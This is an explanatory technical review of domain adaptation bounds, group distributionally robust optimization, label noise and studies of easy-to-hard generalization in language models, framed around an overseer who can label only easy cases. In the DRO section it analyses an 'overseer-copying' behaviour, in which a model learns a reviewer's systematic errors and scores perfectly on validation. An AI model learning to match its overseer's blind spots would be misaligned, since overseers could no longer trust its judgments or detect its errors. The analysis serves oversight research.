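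A second pair of examples shows that importance weighting can help or hurt when the learner's data don't show which it will do. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" elsewhere. The target inputs all lie above 0.9. The learner can only choose a cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which gets only the top tenth of the training inputs wrong. Importance weighting ignores everything below 0.9 and moves the cut-off to 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the correct target answers are "yes", but raises it from zero to 100% if they are "no". The second case, as described, violates covariate shift because the same inputs have different correct answers in training and in the target, but interleaving the source and target points, as before, fixes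 this.

Unlabelled hard cases can still be useful. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the learner needs no more labels than in ordinary training.

### When source labels are worth more than target labels

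The impossibility results concern the worst case, and the HΔH bound can be far too pessimistic in favourable ones. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner must find a cut-off at ½. Half of the training examples fall in the test range, so 2,000 of them are about as good as 1,000 matched ones, and the error approaches zero as data accumulate. But ½d is 0.5, because the interval from 0 to 1 contains half of the training inputs and all of the test inputs. The HΔH bound on test error therefore never falls below 50%.

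Hanneke and Kpotufe propose a different measure, the transfer exponent ρ. A rule's excess error is its error minus the lowest error of any rule in H. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant K satisfies

(excess target error)^ρ ≤ K × (excess source error)

for every rule in H. If the labels contain no noise, the target error falls roughly as n^(−1/ρ) with n source labels, compared with 1/n for n target labels. When ρ is 1, source labels are as good as target labels, up to a constant factor. When ρ is 2, 10,000 source labels are worth about 100 target labels. When ρ is ½, 100 source labels are worth about 10,000 target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe call cases with ρ below 1 "super-transfer".

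Super-transfer can happen when the source labels are less noisy than the target labels, as when the source is a controlled laboratory and the target is the outside world. This fits an overseer with clean labels for easy cases. Super-transfer can also happen when the source inputs cluster around the boundary between the two answers, where they are most informative. Easy cases usually don't do this, since borderline claims tend to be hard. If easy cases become rarer towards the boundary, ρ tends to be above 1. If only hard cases occur near the boundary, no finite ρ exists, because rules that differ only in that region fit the easy cases equally well.

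The exponent is also asymmetric, unlike the divergence, so transfer from hard cases to easy ones may be better than transfer from easy to hard. The exponent can be finite even when the domains don't overlap. For example, if the correct answer depends only on an input's direction from a central point, a learner can use examples at one distance to learn the answers at every other distance. But a finite exponent requires the best source rule to be a best rule for the target too. As with λ, an overseer can't confirm this without labels for hard cases.

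Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe a way to decide which labels to buy when source and target labels have different prices. The learner buys both in growing batches. After each purchase, it considers every rule that fits the source labels almost as well as the best rule does, and checks how often these rules disagree with the best one on unlabelled target inputs. If the disagreement is small enough, the source labels suffice. If the best source rule also suits the target, the total cost is close to the minimum, and the learner doesn't need to know ρ. In the publisher's example, the overseer-copying behaviour would correctly make the check fail. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical, and nobody can list all the rules that a large neural network might learn.

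### Guarantees for large models

Most of this theory describes a learner trained from scratch, not a pre-trained language model. Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, discuss evidence that pre-training reduces how many parameters later training effectively has to adjust. Later training may therefore choose from a smaller set of rules, which would reduce both the divergence and the sampling correction. But *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) concludes that existing domain adaptation theory is insufficient for pre-trained models, and develops new theory under which larger pre-trained models need fewer examples from the target.

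*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives informative generalisation bounds for language models that judge other models' outputs. It does this by measuring only the complexity of what the judge learns after pre-training. However, each bound applies to one mix of prompts and one way of generating the outputs. If either changes, calculating a new bound requires a labelled sample from the new distribution, which the overseer lacks for hard cases.

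*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a guarantee transfers. In this method, a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, which is set using labelled examples to limit the error rate. When the threshold was set on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the Qwen and Gemma models could not answer any questions from ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, under the guarantee. In a second test, from one collection of factual questions to another, no strategy produced any answers, even when it used labels from the target, so the shift can't fully explain that failure. The first failure was safe because the threshold was too strict, but a threshold set on easy cases could be too lenient for hard ones.

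## Does reweighting or distributionally robust training protect the cases that go wrong?

A model can do well on average while failing on a small group of cases, because ordinary training minimizes the average loss. The loss on a case is high when the model gives the labelled answer a low probability. Suppose the publisher's labels are all correct and training could produce either of two models. Model A gets 2% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones wrong, and model B gets 6% and 12% wrong. Deployment has four easy cases for every hard one, so A's overall error rate is 6.6% and B's is 7.2%. Training for average error favours A, but a publisher who worries most about the hard cases would rather have B.

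Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) builds that worry into training. The overseer specifies a set of distributions, and training looks for the model that does best on whichever distribution in the set is worst for it. If θ stands for the model's parameters and S for the set, DRO solves

min over θ of [ max over Q in S of the expected loss of θ on Q ].

DRO amounts to training on a mix chosen by an adversary, who keeps shifting the data towards whatever the current model does badly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, under mild conditions the DRO solution also has the lowest average loss on some fixed mix. Finding that mix is no easier than solving the DRO problem. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so such a mix may not exist. In their counterexample,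 a compromise model has a loss of at most 0.6 on each of two cases, but however the cases are weighted, the model with the lowest average loss has a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

If the set S contains every distribution within a large distance of the training data, training may reduce the model's accuracy to guard against distributions that will never occur. Group DRO uses a narrower set. It divides the training data into groups and lets the adversary mix them in any proportions. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so group DRO minimizes the highest group loss. If the two groups were the easy and hard cases, it would choose model B.

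### How group DRO works

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

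Suppose η is 0.1, the easy and hard groups start with equal weights, and their losses are 0.2 and 2. After each group has come up once, the hard group's weight is 0.545. If the losses stayed the same, it would be 0.86 after ten rounds. In practice the model improves on the hard cases as their weight grows, which slows the shift. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

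Group DRO was tested on three datasets with a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on most training examples but doesn't determine the right answer. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. The task in CelebA is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" usually go with contradiction, and the smallest of the dataset's six groups contains 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

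With standard settings, group DRO helped substantially on only one of the three datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it raised test accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds, left it at 41.1% on CelebA, and raised it from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. The networks were overparameterized, meaning that they had enough parameters to fit practically every training example, including those in the smallest groups. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both near their minimum, so the adversary's reweighting has almost no effect. The failures appeared only on new examples, because a network can memorize the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to ignore the background.

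Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either added a large L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters small, or stopped training early. A regularized network gets some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With a strong L2 penalty on CelebA, ordinary training got 40.4% of the worst group's training examples and 37.8% of its test examples right, while group DRO got 93.4% and 86.7% right.

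The table gives test accuracies after tuning the settings for each method. "Fixed weights" means sampling every group equally often.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Fixed weights: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
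| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4. Small groups are easier to memorize, so some of these runs also added a correction of C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group. In a separate test on Waterbirds, this correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

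### Why fixed weights fade

Importance weighting by density ratios has the same problem in overparameterized networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images were classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost vanished. Networks trained with different weights gave the same label to individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

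The explanation comes from linear models. If a classifier can separate two classes perfectly, it can always reduce the loss further by becoming more confident, whatever the weights are. As training continues, the boundary between the classes settles where the gap on either side is widest. That position depends only on where the nearest examples lie, so giving one of them 256 times the weight doesn't move the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal theory of the effect for deep networks.

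Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, another common form of regularization, did not. The weights' effect therefore depends on a setting that seems unrelated to them, and it also depends on training time. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their effect. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so weights may still work in short fine-tuning runs.

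### Simpler remedies

Byrd and Lipton also trained networks after removing some examples of one class. Unlike weighting, this had a lasting effect on how many test images the networks assigned to each class, probably because it can remove the examples that determine the boundary. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested such subsampling as a remedy, cutting every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Averaged over the three datasets above and a fourth dataset of online comments, subsampling reached 78.8% worst-group accuracy and took 5 minutes per pass through the data, while group DRO reached 80.5% and took 39 minutes. Subsampling worked almost as well without strong regularization as with it.

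The exception was MultiNLI, where subsampling reached 68.9% and group DRO reached 78.0%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious pattern in MultiNLI affects only a small part of the data, so discarding over 95% of the examples hurts performance more than it helps.

Their results also make group DRO look less impressive than it did in 2019. They tuned ordinary training thoroughly and picked the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data (labelled examples held back from training). That model reached 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for group DRO, a difference within the margin of error. When they picked models by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points on the worst group. Having group labels for validation mattered more than using them in training.

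*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that much of the damage from spurious correlations lies in the last layer of a network, which combines the features computed by earlier layers into an answer. The paper trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% with the backgrounds removed. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its answers relied too heavily on the background. Retraining only the last layer of a normally trained network, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, gave worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, close to those of group DRO.

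This is encouraging for an overseer who can get a few good labels for hard cases, because a few may be enough if the network has already learned the right features. Networks don't always learn them. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the correct feature well after training on artificial images in which a very simple misleading feature always agreed with a much more complex correct one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally made stronger corrections than last-layer retraining but needed more computation.

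### Group DRO in language-model training

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It groups problems by how often the model has recently solved them, so "hard" here means hard for the model, regardless of what the overseer can check. The groups change as the model improves, and those with a higher average loss get more weight. The share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the one with 8 billion. In a smaller study on one mathematics benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

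A second version leaves the weights unchanged and varies how many attempts the model makes at each training problem, holding the average constant. Its gains were about as large. Some of the benefit of emphasizing hard problems may therefore come from using more compute on the problems the model learns most from, as in the history exam.

Other researchers apply DRO to preference data, often through direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) protects the group of people whose preferences the model fits worst. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects against any distribution of preferences within a chosen distance of the data. *TPO* (2026) protects against both shifts between groups and shifts in prompts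 and preferences.

In the mathematics experiments, the answers could be checked during training, so repeated failures on a group meant the model was getting those problems wrong. With preference data, high loss may instead come from a wrong label. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that robust preference training concentrates on high-loss examples, and lists systematically wrong preference labels among its limitations.

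### When the worst group has the worst labels

A high loss means that the model and the label disagree. DRO treats every disagreement as a model error, so it gives extra weight to mislabelled examples as well as to real failures.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They used forms of DRO that need no groups and instead emphasize the examples with the highest losses. On the original data, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. After they removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, chosen for their high losses, DRO became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, which barely affected ordinary training but made DRO much worse again.

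Group DRO has the same weakness. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, trained a simple classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, and flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. The flipped labels kept that group's loss above the others', so Group DRO ended up training only on it and gave no weight to the small group it should have protected. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, cite earlier studies which suggest that label errors can severely degrade many methods for protecting small groups, whether or not those methods are given each example's group.

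The flipped labels in these experiments were random, whereas the errors of the publisher's editor follow a pattern that a model can learn. Measure the loss of each behaviour by the share of the editor's labels it disagrees with:

| Behaviour | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average objective | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0% | 30% | 6% | 30% |
| Overseer-copying | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

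Both objectives favour copying, but the worst-group objective favours it five times as strongly. This difference matters if something else in training favours the intended behaviour. Suppose regularization adds a penalty of 0.1 for the extra complexity of learning the editor's blind spot. Copying then has a total loss of 0.1 under either objective. The intended behaviour has a loss of 0.06 under the average objective, so training favours it, but a loss of 0.3 under the worst-group objective, so training favours copying. The same reversal happens for any penalty between 0.06 and 0.3.

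Choosing the groups more cleverly makes this worse. Suppose the editor notices that studies with impressive-looking methods are often troublesome and puts 80 of them in their own group, which happens to include all 60 errors. The intended behaviour then conflicts with 75% of the labels in its worst group. Validation won't reveal the problem if the editor also labels the validation data, because a model that copies the editor's judgments will get a perfect score.

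### Can better algorithms fix this?

Zhai and colleagues' fix, DORO, discards the small fraction of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In their tests, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA and from 63.9% to 68.0% on online comments. Plain DRO had done slightly worse than ordinary training on both datasets.

For the publisher, the result would depend on what the model has already learned. If it has learned the intended behaviour, its highest losses are on the 60 mislabelled cases. Discarding 6% of the data would remove exactly those cases, and the remaining data would favour neither behaviour. If the model already copies the editor, its losses on the 60 wrong labels are low, so DORO keeps them. If it hasn't yet learned much statistics, it also has high losses on correctly labelled hard cases, so DORO may throw away the examples the model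 most needs.

DORO's guarantee covers errors of any kind, including systematic ones, but it is too weak to help here. Its upper bound on the worst group's loss is always at least (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1−ε)), where α is the smallest group's share of the data, ε is the share of bad examples, and σ limits how large the losses typically get. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.06, this is about 3.8σ. If the loss is an error rate, σ can be close to 1, so a bound of about 3.8σ rules nothing out, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

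Another approach, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), lets the adversary emphasize only groups that a simple rule can describe. This protects against random errors, since no simple rule picks them out. The method clearly beat several alternatives in tests with random label noise on Waterbirds and CelebA. It would not protect against the editor's errors, because "studies that use this kind of method" is a simple rule.

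Piratla and colleagues' algorithm instead gives more weight to the group whose training examples most reduce the average loss across all groups. In the experiment with the mislabelled group, it avoided concentrating on that group and reduced the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25. It would be less likely to avoid the editor's errors, since learning them lowers the measured loss on hard cases without raising it on easy ones.

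The repairs with the best chance against systematic errors use correct labels from another source. Jo and colleagues start with a small reference set that has correct labels and known groups, and give more weight to training examples that resemble reference examples with the same label. A study that the editor wrongly marked as sound would probably look unlike the sound studies in the reference set, and so get little weight. This method also worked when the label errors were concentrated in the smallest groups, where an earlier repair failed. The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also tolerates many errors in the main training set if a small target set is clean, and the paper recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of that target set.

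The publisher could build such a set by paying a statistician to label some of the 200 hard cases. If nobody can label them correctly, group DRO is safer when applied only to groups that the editor labels well, such as easy cases from different fields of science.

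## How well do language models trained on easy questions answer hard ones?

Researchers use exam questions to test how well language models trained only on easy cases handle hard ones, because theory gives no useful guarantee of how they will do. Two such studies reached very different conclusions, partly because they defined "hard" differently.

### How much of the gain do easy questions deliver?

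Hase and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on hard test questions in three conditions: after training on easy questions, after training on the same number of hard questions, and with no training on the task. From these they calculated the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), the share of the gain from hard training data that easy training data also delivers:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

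In an example from Hase and colleagues, the untrained model got 83.1% of the hard questions right. Easy training raised this to 89.7% and hard training to 89.9%. Easy training therefore achieved 6.6 of the 6.8 percentage points gained from hard training, an SGR of 97%. SGR would be zero if easy training left accuracy unchanged.

Their main model was Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, and they checked some results on smaller Llama-2 models and the Mixtral and Qwen families. They used four datasets: ARC (school science), five science and mathematics subjects from MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how poorly smaller models predicted the answer.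 On GSM8K, for instance, they counted problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six or more as hard.

The experiments also used three training methods. In-context learning puts up to ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the model's internal representations. QLoRA fine-tunes a small set of added parameters. Linear probing and QLoRA used 160 examples.

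With in-context learning, SGR was between 70% and 100% on every dataset: 96% or more on ARC, 97% on MMLU, 79% on GSM8K and 72% on StrategyQA. With QLoRA, it stayed in that range on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA but was lower on GSM8K. When tested on all GSM8K problems together, models trained on easy problems did about as well as models trained on hard ones, because they did better on the easy and medium problems. That advantage doesn't help an overseer who mainly cares about the hard problems.

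Some of these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% margin of error is 10 percentage points for ARC sorted by grade, but 59 for MMLU, 60 for GSM8K and 93 for StrategyQA, so the StrategyQA result is compatible with no transfer. The hard test sets for MMLU, GSM8K and StrategyQA contained only a few hundred questions each. SGR also divides by the gain from hard training, and when that gain is small, small errors in measured accuracy change the ratio a lot.

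Training questions eventually became less useful as they got easier. When Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2 on college questions using in-context learning, SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones, so even 3rd-grade science questions gave more than half the gain that college questions did. Model size made little difference, with SGR on MMLU close to 100% at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These results are from 2024, and the models tested are now far behind the best available.

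### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, set aside people's opinions of difficulty and used item response theory. This is a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Here the "students" were thousands of language models whose results were already public. In the simplest version of the theory, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

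P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θⱼ − βᵢ))),

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance on one that is a unit easier, and a 12% chance on one that is two units harder. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers together.

This version has one parameter per question. Kordi and colleagues also tried versions with more, such as one for the chance of guessing correctly, but these gave strange results. The most complex version put questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the scale. The simple version was also stable. It ranked the questions in almost the same order when fitted to a random quarter of the models.

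They sorted the questions in each of six datasets by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins. The datasets were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics (MATH), a mixed set of reasoning puzzles (BBH) and a set of long mystery stories (MuSR). They then fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. All seven models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow users' requests.

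Training helped less as the difficulty gap between the training bin and the test bin grew. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on nearby bins after training on the easiest one, but the improvement faded quickly and was poor from about the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. When the gap was large, fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy. Training on hard questions also generalized poorly to easy ones, and on BBH it made models worse at them.

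The pattern was clearer on some datasets than on others. On ARC, almost no combination of training and test bins made a difference. On GSM8K, Qwen models transferred moderately well between difficulty levels, while Llama models mostly did not. Still, Kordi and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have overestimated transfer between levels, and that training data should cover the whole range of difficulty.

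### Why do the results disagree?

Kordi and colleagues' first explanation is that people and models find different questions hard. They compared their rankings with human measures such as school grade, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. Some were negative, such as −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro. (Their MATH set contained only problems from the hardest of the dataset's five levels, which leaves less variation in difficulty for any measure to track.)

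If school grade is a poor measure of what is hard for a model, then 3rd-grade and 8th-grade questions may contain a similar mix of easy and hard questions for it. Training on either would then work about equally well, and SGR would be high without any real transfer from easy to hard. This is probably part of the explanation, but two results suggest it isn't all of it. SGR also stayed high when Hase and colleagues measured difficulty by smaller models' errors instead of human criteria. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used a human measure and found a pattern like that of Kordi and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each of seven levels of competition mathematics, graded by how many students had solved each problem, and it improved most on problems close to its training level.

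A second explanation is that the decline shows up with ten narrow bins but not with two or three broad groups. Hase and colleagues' result with 3rd-grade questions supports this, since the decline appeared when they widened the gap between training and test questions. But narrower bins can't account for all of the difference, because some of their other comparisons also had wide gaps. For three of their measures, the easy group was the bottom 30% of questions and the hard group the top 30%, so the average easy question was at the 15th percentile and the average hard one at the 85th. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, transfer was already poor across a smaller gap, between the easiest bin and the sixth, whose averages are at the 5th and 55th percentiles.

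The starting models may matter more. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which has been through pre-training but not instruction tuning. Base models often do badly on a task until they are shown what kind of response it calls for. On GSM8K, Llama-2 got 4.8% of all problems right with a general instruction to think step by step, and 56.2% with eight solved examples. An instruction-tuned model has already made most of this improvement, so further training has less room to help and is more likely to do harm. Its developers may also have trained it on many hard questions with correct labels. Comparing it before and after a little training on easy questions therefore doesn't isolate the effect of easy supervision.

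Kordi and colleagues saw this kind of damage. When they fine-tuned models on the solutions that come with the MATH dataset, accuracy fell substantially for every model, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. The problems were the same, so the drop was caused by how the solutions were written, not by the problems' difficulty. Their training was also much heavier than Hase and colleagues'. They adjusted all of a model's parameters over five passes through the data, or about 750 updates on MMLU-Pro, whereas Hase and colleagues' QLoRA runs typically made 12 updates to a small set of added parameters. Heavy fine-tuning could explain why some scores fell below the starting point, but it doesn't explain why the gains were largest between neighbouring bins.

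The last explanation is that the studies use different measures. SGR divides the gain from easy training by the gain from hard training, while Kordi and colleagues report the raw change in accuracy. Suppose a base model gets 40% of hard questions right, and easy and hard training raise this to 55% and 57%. SGR is 15/17, or 88%. Now suppose an instruction-tuned version of the model starts at 56% and ends at the same two scores. Easy training now lowers accuracy by one point, and SGR is (55 − 56)/(57 − 56), or −100%, although the trained models are as accurate as in the first case. Both studies could therefore be right about their own models. SGR can also be high when training does harm. If easy and hard training each lowered accuracy by five points, it would be 100%.

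Neither study isolated any of these explanations by changing one factor at a time. The starting model and the scale can account for much of the difference in tone between the two papers, but both sets of results show the decline with distance, which is probably real.

### Whose difficulty matters to an overseer?

Ranking questions by models' answers doesn't show which ones an overseer can label reliably. Kordi and colleagues' hardest bin for ARC includes a 3rd-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Any overseer could label it, but large Llama and Qwen models got it wrong. The easiest bin for MMLU-Pro includes a college question about classifying an enzyme, which many overseers couldn't answer.

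Human measures of difficulty better reflect what an overseer can label, but they can still mislead. A publisher's editor can answer 8th-grade science questions as reliably as 3rd-grade ones, and a patient person can check an arithmetic problem with eight steps. Much of what Hase and colleagues call hard is therefore easy for an overseer to label. The college questions in MMLU are a better test, and Hase and colleagues say they couldn't have labelled MMLU themselves, but the margin of error on that result was 59 points. They also warn that their findings may not extend to questions that people can't label reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific ones.

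People are not always good judges of difficulty either. Ding and colleagues asked volunteers which question in a pair was harder. The volunteers agreed best with model-based difficulty scores on GSM8K, but many said they couldn't easily rank pairs from ARC. Kordi and colleagues note that Ding and colleagues had selected models whose rankings matched human judgements, which may be one reason the two studies differ on how well people and models agree.

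The model's own difficulties still matter, because they affect what easy training has to accomplish:

| | The model can work out the answer | The model lacks the knowledge or skill |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer can label the case** | Little training is needed | The overseer can train on the case directly |
| **The overseer cannot label the case** | Easy training may be enough to get the answer | Easy training would have to produce something new |

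The weak correlation between human and model difficulty suggests that all four combinations of easy and hard are common. An overseer benefits when a case is hard for people but not for the model. In the publisher's example, some of the 200 hard cases may depend on statistics that the editor never studied but that appeared many times in the model's pre-training data. Tests that sort questions only by human difficulty mix these cases with ones that neither the editor nor the model can handle, and an average over both kinds is a poor measure of the model's performance on either.

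A model that can solve hard questions may also fail easier ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, wrote pairs of questions in which the harder one required everything the easier one did and more. For instance, the easier question asks how many bedrooms are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one asks how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. GPT-4 Turbo, the most consistent model, had a 92.2% chance of solving the easier question when it had solved the harder one. Training on hard examples improved this consistency more than training on easy ones. These results are a reason to keep testing easy cases too, though they don't contradict Hase and colleagues, because they concern transfer from hard to easy.

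### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments support parts of both studies. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the best training difficulty depends on the amount of data. They fine-tuned small Qwen2.5-Math models and measured a problem's difficulty by the length of its worked solution. On one set of math problems, training on the middle third by difficulty gave the best test accuracy (68.3%, against 61.1% for the easiest third and 61.7% for the hardest). On another set, the easiest third did best. Removing the hardest tenth of the data helped when the training set was small, and removing the easiest tenth helped when it was large. Sorscher and colleagues had found much the same with images.

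Liu and colleagues explain this with two gaps. The generalization gap is the loss from learning the training distribution imperfectly, and it tends to be large when the data are hard and few. The extrapolation gap is the loss from testing on a different distribution, and it is large when the training data are too easy. More data shrink the generalization gap but do little to reduce the extrapolation gap, so the best training difficulty rises with the size of the training set. It also rises with the strength of the starting model, because a stronger model needs to change less to learn hard material.

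They observed both gaps on artificial arithmetic problems, measuring difficulty by the number of operations. They first trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned copies on problems with 6, 10 or 14 and tested them on problems with up to 20. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems improved accuracy on easy tests but lowered it on harder ones. With too little data, fine-tuning on very hard problems lowered accuracy at every level. These results help explain why studies disagree about which difficulty is best to train on. They do less to explain why Hase and colleagues disagree with Kordi and colleagues, because both used fairly small training sets of at most about 1,200 examples.

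Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, also generated their own problems, so the models had probably not seen them before. They trained Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 models on easier problems and tested them on harder ones. One task was a logic puzzle in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The models were trained on puzzles with three to six characters and tested on puzzles with seven to ten. On this task and one type of arithmetic problem, supervised fine-tuning sometimes made models less accurate on the harder levels, whereas reinforcement learning generally helped. In all settings, accuracy was higher on the levels used in training than on the harder ones.

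*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, a 2026 paper on problems that can be drawn as graphs, reports a similar split. Training on small problems improved models' performance on larger ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examined on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own answers. Students trained only on grade-school mathematics or only on very hard mathematics generally did worse than those trained on a mixture.

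These results make Hase and colleagues' conclusion look optimistic for plain fine-tuning on problems that require longer chains of reasoning, but they are less relevant to questions that mainly require knowledge. They also don't cover the strongest current systems, since Mordig and colleagues' largest model had 9 billion parameters and Liu and colleagues' main experiments used models with at most 7 billion.

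### Does easy training draw out what the model already knows?

Ten school science questions contain almost none of the knowledge that a college physics exam requires. Hase and colleagues therefore suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model acquired in pre-training, instead of teaching it new ones. The model may already represent whether a statement is true, in much the same way for easy and hard statements, and the examples may lead it to use that representation when it answers.

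A simpler possibility is that the examples only show the model the format, such as replying with one of four letters. Hase and colleagues tested this with trivially simple questions in the same format as MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy depended on how hard the examples were, and in three of four comparisons the best set beat the others by a statistically significant margin. Format therefore isn't the whole explanation, since every set would then have worked equally well. The choice of examples also affects how much of its knowledge the model uses, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which difficulty doesn't matter.

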